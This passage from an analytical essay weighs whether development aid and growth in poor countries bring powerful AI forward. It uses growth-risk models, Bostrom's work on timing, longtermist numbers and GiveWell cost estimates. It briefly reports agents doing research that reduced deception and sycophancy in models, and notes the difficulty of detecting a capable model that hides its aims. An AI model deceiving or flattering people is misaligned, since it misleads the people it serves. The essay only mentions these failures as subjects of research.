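In one of their examples, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people go on consuming the same share of their income, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep consumption at the same level and spend all the extra income on safety, the share they consume, x, halves, and so does the hazard.

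Richer people have more reason to choose safety, because an extra dollar is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a number, γ, to measure how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and they take 1.5 as a typical estimate. At that value, doubling someone's income makes an extra dollar worth about a third as much to them. The hazard rate then rises while people are fairly poor and falls once they are rich, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. But if γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate falls too slowly and catastrophe is still certain eventually.

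Some evidence suggests that rich societies do behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as one possible example of a turn towards safety. But spending specifically on preventing human extinction has been tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million a year as of 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They consider this a large underestimate, because it excludes the cost of regulations and of precautions that people take for other reasons.

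In their simulation, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival if the present hazard rate is 0.1% a year. Jumping ten years ahead in everything raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly two in a million for each day.

In this simulation, the hazard rate falls by only about 0.4% a year in the long run, so well over half of the remaining risk comes more than a century from now. The simulation is therefore a poor guide to a world with one very dangerous decade soon and much less danger afterwards.

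### When the danger comes from the change itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, where the hazard rate depends on the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, so developing ten technologies in one year is as risky as developing them over twenty. Faster development lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, for instance because regulators can examine only so many new systems at a time.

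To combine the two kinds of risk, suppose powerful AI is ten years away, the state risk until then is 0.1% a year, and the transition to AI adds 0.10 to the cumulative risk at the normal pace. Suppose also that AI ends the other dangers if the transition goes well. Now suppose all development, including AI, goes 10% faster.

| | State part of cumulative risk | Transition part | Chance of catastrophe |
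|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 0.010 | 0.100 | 10.4% |
| 10% faster, ζ = 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.095 | 9.9% |
| 10% faster, ζ = 1 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 10.3% |
| 10% faster, ζ = 2 | 0.009 | 0.110 | 11.2% |

The break-even value of ζ is about 1.1. When the transition is ten times as dangerous as the wait, the added risk from haste outweighs the benefit of a shorter wait even if haste makes accidents only slightly more likely. Nobody has measured ζ for AI.

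Good policy can raise the break-even value, because people take more precautions while technology is advancing quickly. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's break-even value rises from 1 to 5 once people are making sacrifices for safety. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring a city's sewage for new viruses protects against leaks from all of its laboratories, while each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of work. A better method for detecting deception could help every company, but somebody still has to test each new model.

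Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put the conclusion more strongly in a revision with the same title: the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. They still allow that growth can be too fast. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. But the safest pace remains above zero as long as any state risk exists.

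### What if safety needs calendar time?

All of these results assume that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, and x now stands for protective tools and policies that improve with the calendar, whatever happens to technology:

x = 1 ÷ (1 + t)²

If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. This is Yudkowsky's third premise, that safety advances at its own pace and technology doesn't slow down to match it. The model can't refute him, because it gives the opposite result only if we assume that safety keeps up.

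Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version treats the world's safety policy as a single sensible decision. He argued that a world that made decisions that way would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough to stop COVID-19 early. Countries take dangerous risks because they fear their rivals, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. Trammell replied that people's neglect of the distant future is probably a bigger problem than their failure to cooperate across borders. The model already includes that neglect, since its planner gives less weight to later years.

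Shulman's objection seems stronger for AI. Even someone who cares only about the next 20 years has good reason to be cautious about a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, yet American politicians hesitate to slow down partly because China might not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result, but they think policy would have to fail badly and for a long time.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises another objection. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, but he points out that in the 2020 model they come from consumption. The most worrying dangers plausibly come from technology, and people can't remove those by consuming less. The 2024 version links the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does so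 only partly, because the model still assumes that society can always make itself safe enough by giving up some of the gains from new technology.

### Is growth in poor countries this kind of speed-up?

Growth in poor countries is very different from pulling Bostrom's lever. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a single variable represents both technology and potential income, so the two always rise together. Catch-up growth, however, raises incomes mostly through technology that already exists elsewhere. If countries outside China would otherwise have grown by 2% a year per person, a lasting 10% rise in their incomes puts them nearly five years ahead, but it brings powerful AI forward by only about a day.

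This should improve safety, because people become richer, and so more willing to pay for protection, while dangerous technology hardly advances. If the world's safety policy depended on its average income, the 1.9% rise in world output would increase caution as much as almost a year of ordinary growth.

But policy on frontier AI depends mainly on the governments and companies of the United States and China. As Kenyans get richer, they may want American models to be tested carefully, but they have little power to insist on it. New Kenyan customers add to the revenue of companies like OpenAI without giving American voters more to lose. So growth in poor countries affects AI more like the unbalanced speed-up in the counterexample than the balanced one in the model.

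AI companies may spend some of the extra revenue on safety, which would reduce the imbalance. If their safety teams grow as fast as everything else and the work is easy to divide, little preparation is lost. If the work is entirely serial, so that each step has to wait for the one before, the full day is lost. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, with more of the day lost the more serial the work is.

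Growth in poor countries can also reduce other dangers. For example, richer health services detect new diseases sooner, although richer countries can afford more laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. A country as large as India would fit the model better if it reached the frontier, because its government would then help decide how the world handles AI. But it would also be one more rival that others might race against.

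### Can AI agents save serial time?

When Yudkowsky wrote, safety research was mostly theory and people did all of it. Much of the work is now experiments on existing models, and AI agents can run many of those experiments. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes the use of agents at Anthropic for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

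AI agents that do safety research weaken the serial-time premise in two ways. They can work through the night, which shortens each step, so a chain of 20 steps need not take 20 years. They also improve as AI does, so if powerful AI comes sooner, capable AI safety researchers come sooner too.

But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures. An agent can try hundreds of methods against a test and keep the best one, but only once somebody has turned the problem into a test. Nobody has yet done that for some problems, such as how to tell whether a model far more capable than its examiners is hiding its aims, so somebody has to judge which line of research is worth following.

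Models still do this badly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would score 60% or more a few times in every hundred attempts, so the best model's score may be partly luck.

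Judgement could therefore become the slowest part of research. Suppose an experiment takes 13 weeks and experts need another four to decide what to try next. If agents cut the experiment to one week, each round takes five weeks instead of 17, and ten rounds take about a year instead of more than three. Adding more agents can't bring those ten rounds below 40 weeks unless the decisions also get faster.

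The same agents also speed up ordinary AI research, where progress is often easier to measure. If they speed it up more than they speed up safety research, they strengthen Yudkowsky's argument. The August results make his premise less certain, but they don't show that safety research can now keep up with any pace of AI progress.

### How bad is one day?

The harm from an earlier date depends on how quickly extra preparation reduces the danger from AI and how much other danger people face while they wait. If powerful AI, once safely built, removes most other threats, then

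gain in survival from a year's delay = fall in AI risk − other risk × (1 − AI risk)

The table applies this to four sets of invented assumptions. It counts each day that powerful AI arrives earlier as a lost day of preparation, so it overstates the harm if safety work speeds up too. "Other risk" covers only catastrophes as irreversible as the one feared from AI.

| AI risk on the expected date | Fall in AI risk from one more year | Other risk per year | Effect of arriving a day earlier on the chance of survival |
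|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 0.1% | 136 in a million lower |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.1% | 11 in a million lower |
| 10% | None | 0.1% | 2 in a million higher |
| 2% | 0.06 points | 0.3% | 6 in a million higher |

The second row is a reasonable middle case for someone who takes the danger seriously. On central assumptions, a 10% rise in incomes outside China brings AI forward by 0.5 to 1.5 days, which in this case would lower the chance of survival by about 6 to 17 in a million. The first row gives a harm twelve times as large, and the last two rows show a benefit. Doubts about the pace of safety research therefore matter at least as much as doubts about whether AI is dangerous, because an extra year is only worth having if research in that year would achieve something.

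Some of the days before powerful AI arrives also do more for safety than others. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones and working on AI safety and governance. A new method for testing models could easily improve safety more than a few extra days without one.

### The case for an earlier date

The only drawback of waiting considered so far is that some other catastrophe might happen first. But about 170,000 people die every day, and powerful AI might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing the technology to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He deliberately considers only the interests of people alive today.

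His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If AI could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building AI immediately then increases life expectancy, compared with never building it, if

(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as the chance is below 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to each life, the limit would fall to 33%.

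Bostrom's models that also allow people to build AI later give less extreme results. In these models, it is usually best to go ahead at once if the risk is low. If the risk is higher, waiting is worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. Very fast progress soon removes the danger, so a long wait is unnecessary. If there is hardly any progress, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and people die in the meantime. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens the best delay, unless life after AI would be much better than life now.

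If we apply his reasoning to the second row of the table above, bringing AI forward by a day would save about 140,000 lives on average, after allowing for the 10% chance of disaster and for the deaths that AI couldn't prevent. The extra risk of 11 in a million to 8.2 billion people would cause about 90,000 deaths on average, so an earlier date would be slightly better. In the first row, it would save about 77,000 lives and cause 1.1 million deaths, so a delay would be much better even for people alive today.

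Counting future generations changes the result. If humanity could last for millions of years, its extinction would destroy vastly more than 8.2 billion lives, and even a tiny reduction in the risk could justify a long wait. This is the case for delay based on longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003. He deliberately leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

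One reply to the longtermist is that people who don't yet exist have no claim to be brought into existence, whereas people alive today could die if we wait. Many philosophers reject this, partly because it makes it hard to explain why it would be wrong to leave a ruined planet to people who will be born only because of that choice.

In reply, Thorstad accepts that future people count but doubts that there will be so many of them. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century from now on, it can expect to survive another four centuries. Even a safety programme that eliminated this century's risk would add only one more. If the risk instead fell to 0.01% per century after this one, the same programme would add about 2,000 centuries. The longtermist case for delay therefore requires today's dangers to be both severe and temporary. That may be true if AI itself would make the world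 safe, but nobody can test that assumption yet.

The timing of a delay may also matter. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before powerful AI exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, and perhaps another year of fairly fast progress after that. He often recommends building the system quickly and then pausing before full use. If he is right, a company could make up for a day of preparation lost before the system exists with less than a day of extra testing afterwards.

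The answer then depends on whether the company would take that time. A company with rivals close behind may not, and Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If nobody will pause at the end, safety researchers have only the time before powerful AI arrives, so each day they lose matters more.

The best date also differs between people. Bostrom points out that old, ill or poor people have more reason to want AI early, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Many of them live in developing countries. A sick 60-year-old in Nigeria could gain more from an early date than a healthy 20-year-old in Norway, but only if the new treatments reach her in time. Effective HIV drugs took years to reach most of the Africans who needed them.

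## Should donors to global health and development count this effect?

Donors who care mainly about people alive today can ignore this effect. On fairly pessimistic assumptions, a $1 billion cash programme causes about 1,000 deaths by bringing powerful AI forward, but does as much good as saving about 110,000 lives. The stakes are far larger for donors who care mainly about future generations, but they can't use the effect to choose between charities, because nobody knows whether such a programme makes the distant future better or worse.

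### Burundi and the case for offsetting

In 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt, Halstead's co-author, considered the objection that growth might hasten dangerous technology. He thought the location of the growth mattered a great deal, because dangerous technologies come sooner mainly when highly technical industries grow in rich countries. In his view, Burundi's catch-up growth adds little to world growth and is unlikely to speed up the risks from AI any time soon. It might also make the world more stable, since people tend to become more tolerant and more attached to democracy as they get richer.

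The numbers support his argument for Burundi. Its economy produces between $2 billion and $3 billion a year, about as much as a $1 billion cash programme might add elsewhere. Even if Burundi's output doubled permanently, powerful AI would arrive only minutes sooner. But Burundi is the easiest case for his argument, which is much weaker for a country like India.

Hillebrandt's fallback argument was that if growth in poor countries does slightly raise the risk, donors can still support it and separately fund work that lowers the risk. A single programme chosen to serve both purposes will probably be mediocre at each. Suppose that avoiding the speed-up means choosing a programme that does 10% less for poor people, while spending 1% of the budget on AI safety would cancel the same harm. Funding the safety work would then sacrifice only a tenth as much help for poor people.

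Others in the same debate thought it was hard to justify speeding up growth at all. Like Christiano, they thought faster growth mainly makes the same future arrive sooner, so its benefits are temporary, while a catastrophe caused by technology that arrived too early could be permanent. That is a reasonable worry about growth in the whole world economy, including its laboratories, but it is a much weaker objection to growth in Burundi. One reply was that if nobody knows whether growth is good in the long run, the same is true of eradicating malaria. This is fair, although someone convinced by the worry could accept that it applies to eradicating malaria too.

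### What would six minutes cost?

The cost of a speed-up to people alive today is

expected lives lost = speed-up in years × fall in risk from a year's delay × people alive

A speed-up of six minutes is towards the top of the range for a $1 billion cash programme. If each year of delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point, the expected loss from a six-minute speed-up (0.0000114 years) is 0.0000114 × 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or about 940 lives.

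That would be a terrible toll if it were a charity programme's only effect. The best source on the benefits is the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates the effect of spending $1 million in Rwanda, which would pay for transfers of about $1,100 to each of 850 households. GiveWell's unit of value is the good done by doubling one person's consumption for a year.

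| Benefit of $1 million in Rwanda | Units of value |
|---|---|
| Higher consumption in households that get cash | 5,736 |
| Higher consumption in other households | 3,630 |
| Fewer deaths | 837 |
| Other effects | 818 |
| Total | 11,021 |

At that rate, $1 billion produces about 11 million units. GiveWell (2025) values saving a life about 100 times as much as doubling a person's income for a year, so the programme does as much good as saving 110,000 lives. The six minutes reduce that good by less than 1%.

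This comparison uses a high estimate of the harm. The six-minute speed-up assumes that the extra income lasts forever, while GiveWell counts ten years of gains to recipients and thinks they fade quickly. A more realistic speed-up of 20 seconds would cause about 50 deaths.

The result doesn't depend much on how we weigh a doubled income against a life. Some readers may object that the two aren't the same kind of thing, and GiveWell (2025) calls its own approach to weighing them ad hoc and unsatisfactory. Its weights draw on the views of its staff, about 70 large donors and some 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. But if a life were worth 200 units instead of 100, the loss would still be below 2% of the benefit. And if we ignore income altogether, GiveWell still expects $1 million to prevent between 4.8 deaths of young children in Rwanda and 9.8 in Mozambique, or 4,800 to 9,800 for $1 billion.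 Those estimates assume half the fall in child deaths that researchers found in a large Kenyan trial.

### How much depends on the value of a delay?

The one-point assumption could be far off in either direction, so the table varies it. The last column also counts the people whom an earlier AI would save. At the rate Bostrom uses, 170,000 deaths a day, about 700 people die every six minutes. If AI has a 90% chance of going well and could then prevent most deaths, its arriving six minutes earlier would save about 580 of them.

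| Fall in the chance of catastrophe from a year's delay | Lives lost through the added risk | Net result, counting deaths that AI prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4,700 | 4,100 lost |
| 1 point | 940 | 360 lost |
| 0.5 points | 470 | 110 saved |
| None | 0 | 580 saved |

If delay does no good, because safety research is making no progress or can't start until powerful AI exists, the speed-up becomes a small benefit. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper, which he reads as a case for speeding up AI. He finds that abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI might kill him before he reaches 65.

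A delay also has some value even if it makes nobody safer, because a catastrophe that comes six minutes later gives everyone six more minutes of life. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, this adds up to about 9,400 years, or roughly 230 lives of 40 years each, which doesn't change the comparison much.

In fact, hardly any view about delay could reverse the result for people alive today. Imagine that one more year would turn certain catastrophe into certain safety. Six minutes out of that year would cost 94,000 lives, which is still fewer than the programme's 110,000. (It would exceed the lower end of GiveWell's range, which is about 67,000.)

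Ordinary differences between charities matter far more than this effect. GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark of about 0.003 units of value per dollar, and since May 2026 it has generally funded only those that do at least six times as well. Cash transfers do three to four times as well as the benchmark. Moving $1 billion from cash to a programme that just meets GiveWell's threshold would do at least as much extra good as saving roughly 70,000 lives, which is at least 70 times the harm from the six minutes. GiveWell warns against taking such figures literally, but donors would clearly do better to spend their time comparing malaria nets with cash than estimating how either affects AI.

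### What if future generations count?

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) puts rough numbers on the longtermist argument. Its lowest estimate of the number of future people is 10^14, which assumes humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century. Its main estimate, 10^24, allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings. The paper also estimates that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending on AI safety and policy would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. The table applies both estimates and still assumes that a year's delay is worth one point.

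| Expected future lives | Lives lost through six minutes | Lives gained through $1 billion of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 11 million | 1 billion |
| 10^18 | 110 billion | 10 trillion |
| 10^24 | 10^17 | 10^19 |

Even in the first row, the loss is a hundred times larger than the good the cash does for people now. So anybody who accepts these numbers and considers nothing else has to conclude that the cash programme is harmful.

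The strongest longtermist objection to the cash programme is that the same money could have paid for safety work, since the last column is nearly 90 times the middle one in every row. The six minutes add about 1% to that objection. The objection doesn't apply to a longtermist who would never have given to safety work, but most people worried about AI timelines would presumably give to it.

The programme also has other effects on the distant future, which are multiplied by the same enormous factor. Bringing powerful AI six minutes sooner raises the chance of catastrophe by about one in nine million. Suppose the other dangers that could permanently end humanity's prospects, such as an engineered pandemic, add up to 0.1% a year. If the programme reduced those dangers by one part in 88,000 over the next ten years, it would cancel the harm. Better-off families might support more stable governments,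 which would help. They might also burn more coal, or raise a child who later works in a badly run virus laboratory. Nobody can measure these effects to one part in 88,000, or even say whether they raise or lower the risk overall.

The following example shows how a tiny effect can be decisive in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the programme's long-run effects come to 11 million lives, gained or lost. If the chance that they are harmful is 51%, the expected loss is 2% of 11 million, or 220,000 lives, which is twice the good the programme does today. If the chance is 49%, the expected gain is 220,000 lives. The decision therefore depends on whether the chance is 49% or 51%, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two. Assuming a larger number of future people makes the problem worse, because even a 50.0001% chance of harm would then be enough to outweigh everything known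 about the programme.

Greaves and MacAskill think the unforeseeable effects of a trivial choice, such as whether to go shopping, plausibly cancel out in expectation. They think money for AI safety is different because somebody is trying to achieve a particular result and is more likely to achieve it than its opposite. Cash transfers fall between the two. A Kenyan family's income can reach an AI company's budget by a definite route, but nobody intends this, and competition for capital and turbines has the opposite effect. So does the cut in the donor's own spending, if the money would otherwise have gone on ordinary purchases in America.

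It is also hard to see why charity should face this test when nothing else does. On the earlier figures, a one-off boost from the programme adds only about $510,000 to AI companies' revenue. About 2,100 people could offset that by cancelling a $20-a-month chatbot subscription for a year. A donor who refuses to fund cash transfers because of their effect on AI timelines should, by the same reasoning, first cancel any such subscription of their own.

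### How much safety spending would cancel the six minutes?

A donor who is still uneasy can follow Hillebrandt's suggestion and pay for an offset. The six minutes add 0.0000114 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if a year's delay is worth one point. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $1 billion removes 0.001 points, so cancelling the six minutes costs

$1 billion × 0.0000114 ÷ 0.001 = about $11 million

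That is 1.1% of the programme. At 20 seconds it would be about $630,000.

The $11 million figure is probably too high for anyone who takes the danger seriously, because it combines two inconsistent assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately assume only a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. But if the whole risk is 0.1%, a year's delay can't reduce it by a full percentage point. Somebody who expects that much from a delay must think the risk is larger, perhaps 10%. In that case, $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and the offset would cost only about $110,000.

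Other published estimates of the cost of reducing catastrophic risk vary widely. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley propose measures against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war that would cost under $400 billion and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points in a decade. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* uses a much lower cost, based on an old estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. The paper interprets this as 30 years of spending to cut a 10% risk by 1% of its size, or 0.1 percentage points.

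| Source of the estimate | Cost of lowering the risk | Cost of cancelling six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill | $1 billion for 0.001 points | $11 million |
| The same, with a 10% risk | $1 billion for 0.1 points | $110,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley | $400 billion for 0.1 points | $46 million |
| 80,000 Hours' older estimate | $3 billion for 0.1 points | $340,000 |

The highest price is about 400 times the lowest, and none of the prices is based on measurement. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what safety work achieves, and Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of their figure would take more space than they have. There is no obvious way to get better evidence. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews the methods a funder might use and rules out randomised trials as impossible. Greaves and MacAskill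 wrote when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it. The field has grown since, so an extra dollar probably achieves less now.

Spending to reduce AI risk might achieve nothing. The economist Charles Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much a country should spend on it. The best amount averaged slightly over 8% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the spending wouldn't reduce it (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

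The offset could also do harm. In the comments under Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026), Yudkowsky writes that the hard part of safety work is making its effect positive, since even useless research does harm by drawing attention away from better work. Michael Dickens, another commenter, believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped it up. If he is right, a carelessly chosen $11 million grant could easily bring powerful AI forward by more than the cash programme does. A donor who wants to offset the programme's effect should therefore look for work that doesn't help companies make better products, such as independent testing or policy research.

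Stopping at an offset is also a little odd. If safety spending is as effective as the cheaper estimates imply, $1 billion of it would save about 8 million present lives in expectation, far more than cash transfers would, and the donor should give much more than $110,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, it would save about 82,000, somewhat fewer than the cash programme's 110,000. Offsetting makes most sense for donors who have already decided to help poor people and want to be sure they do no harm. For donors trying to do the most good, the question is how to divide their money between the two causes, and the six-minute effect hardly changes the answer.

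### How AI timelines change development giving

Powerful AI probably affects growth in poor countries much more than that growth affects AI. If powerful AI is coming soon, it changes which development programmes are worth funding. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by a grantmaker at the large American funder Coefficient Giving, argues that poor countries are likely to fall further behind at first, because automation needs expensive machines and reliable electricity, and saves less money where wages are low. In the paper's central scenario, rich economies automate fully over 15 years and poor ones follow ten years later. After 25 years, average income in developing countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth as much as saving 115 million lives. A $1 billion programme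 would therefore do as much good per dollar as cash transfers if it shortened the lag by about eight hours, though this comparison is very rough because the two funders value income differently.

These numbers depend on AI and robots automating nearly all physical work, and on growth eventually reaching 18% a year. Many economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. Coefficient Giving accepts that the argument becomes much less important if physical work stays hard to automate, and it doesn't yet say which policies would shorten the lag. But people concerned about AI timelines should worry even less about this kind of spending than about cash transfers, because most of its effect would come after powerful AI exists.

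Short timelines also favour help that arrives quickly. More than half of the consumption gain that GiveWell expects for families who receive cash comes after the first year, and a school programme may take 15 years to raise anyone's wages. If powerful AI arrives in 2033, it could make those later gains unnecessary by making everyone rich, or prevent them by causing a catastrophe. Short timelines have a less clear effect on the case for saving lives, because a child saved from malaria this year might die in the same catastrophe, but if AI goes well and its medicines reach her, she could live far longer than GiveWell assumes.
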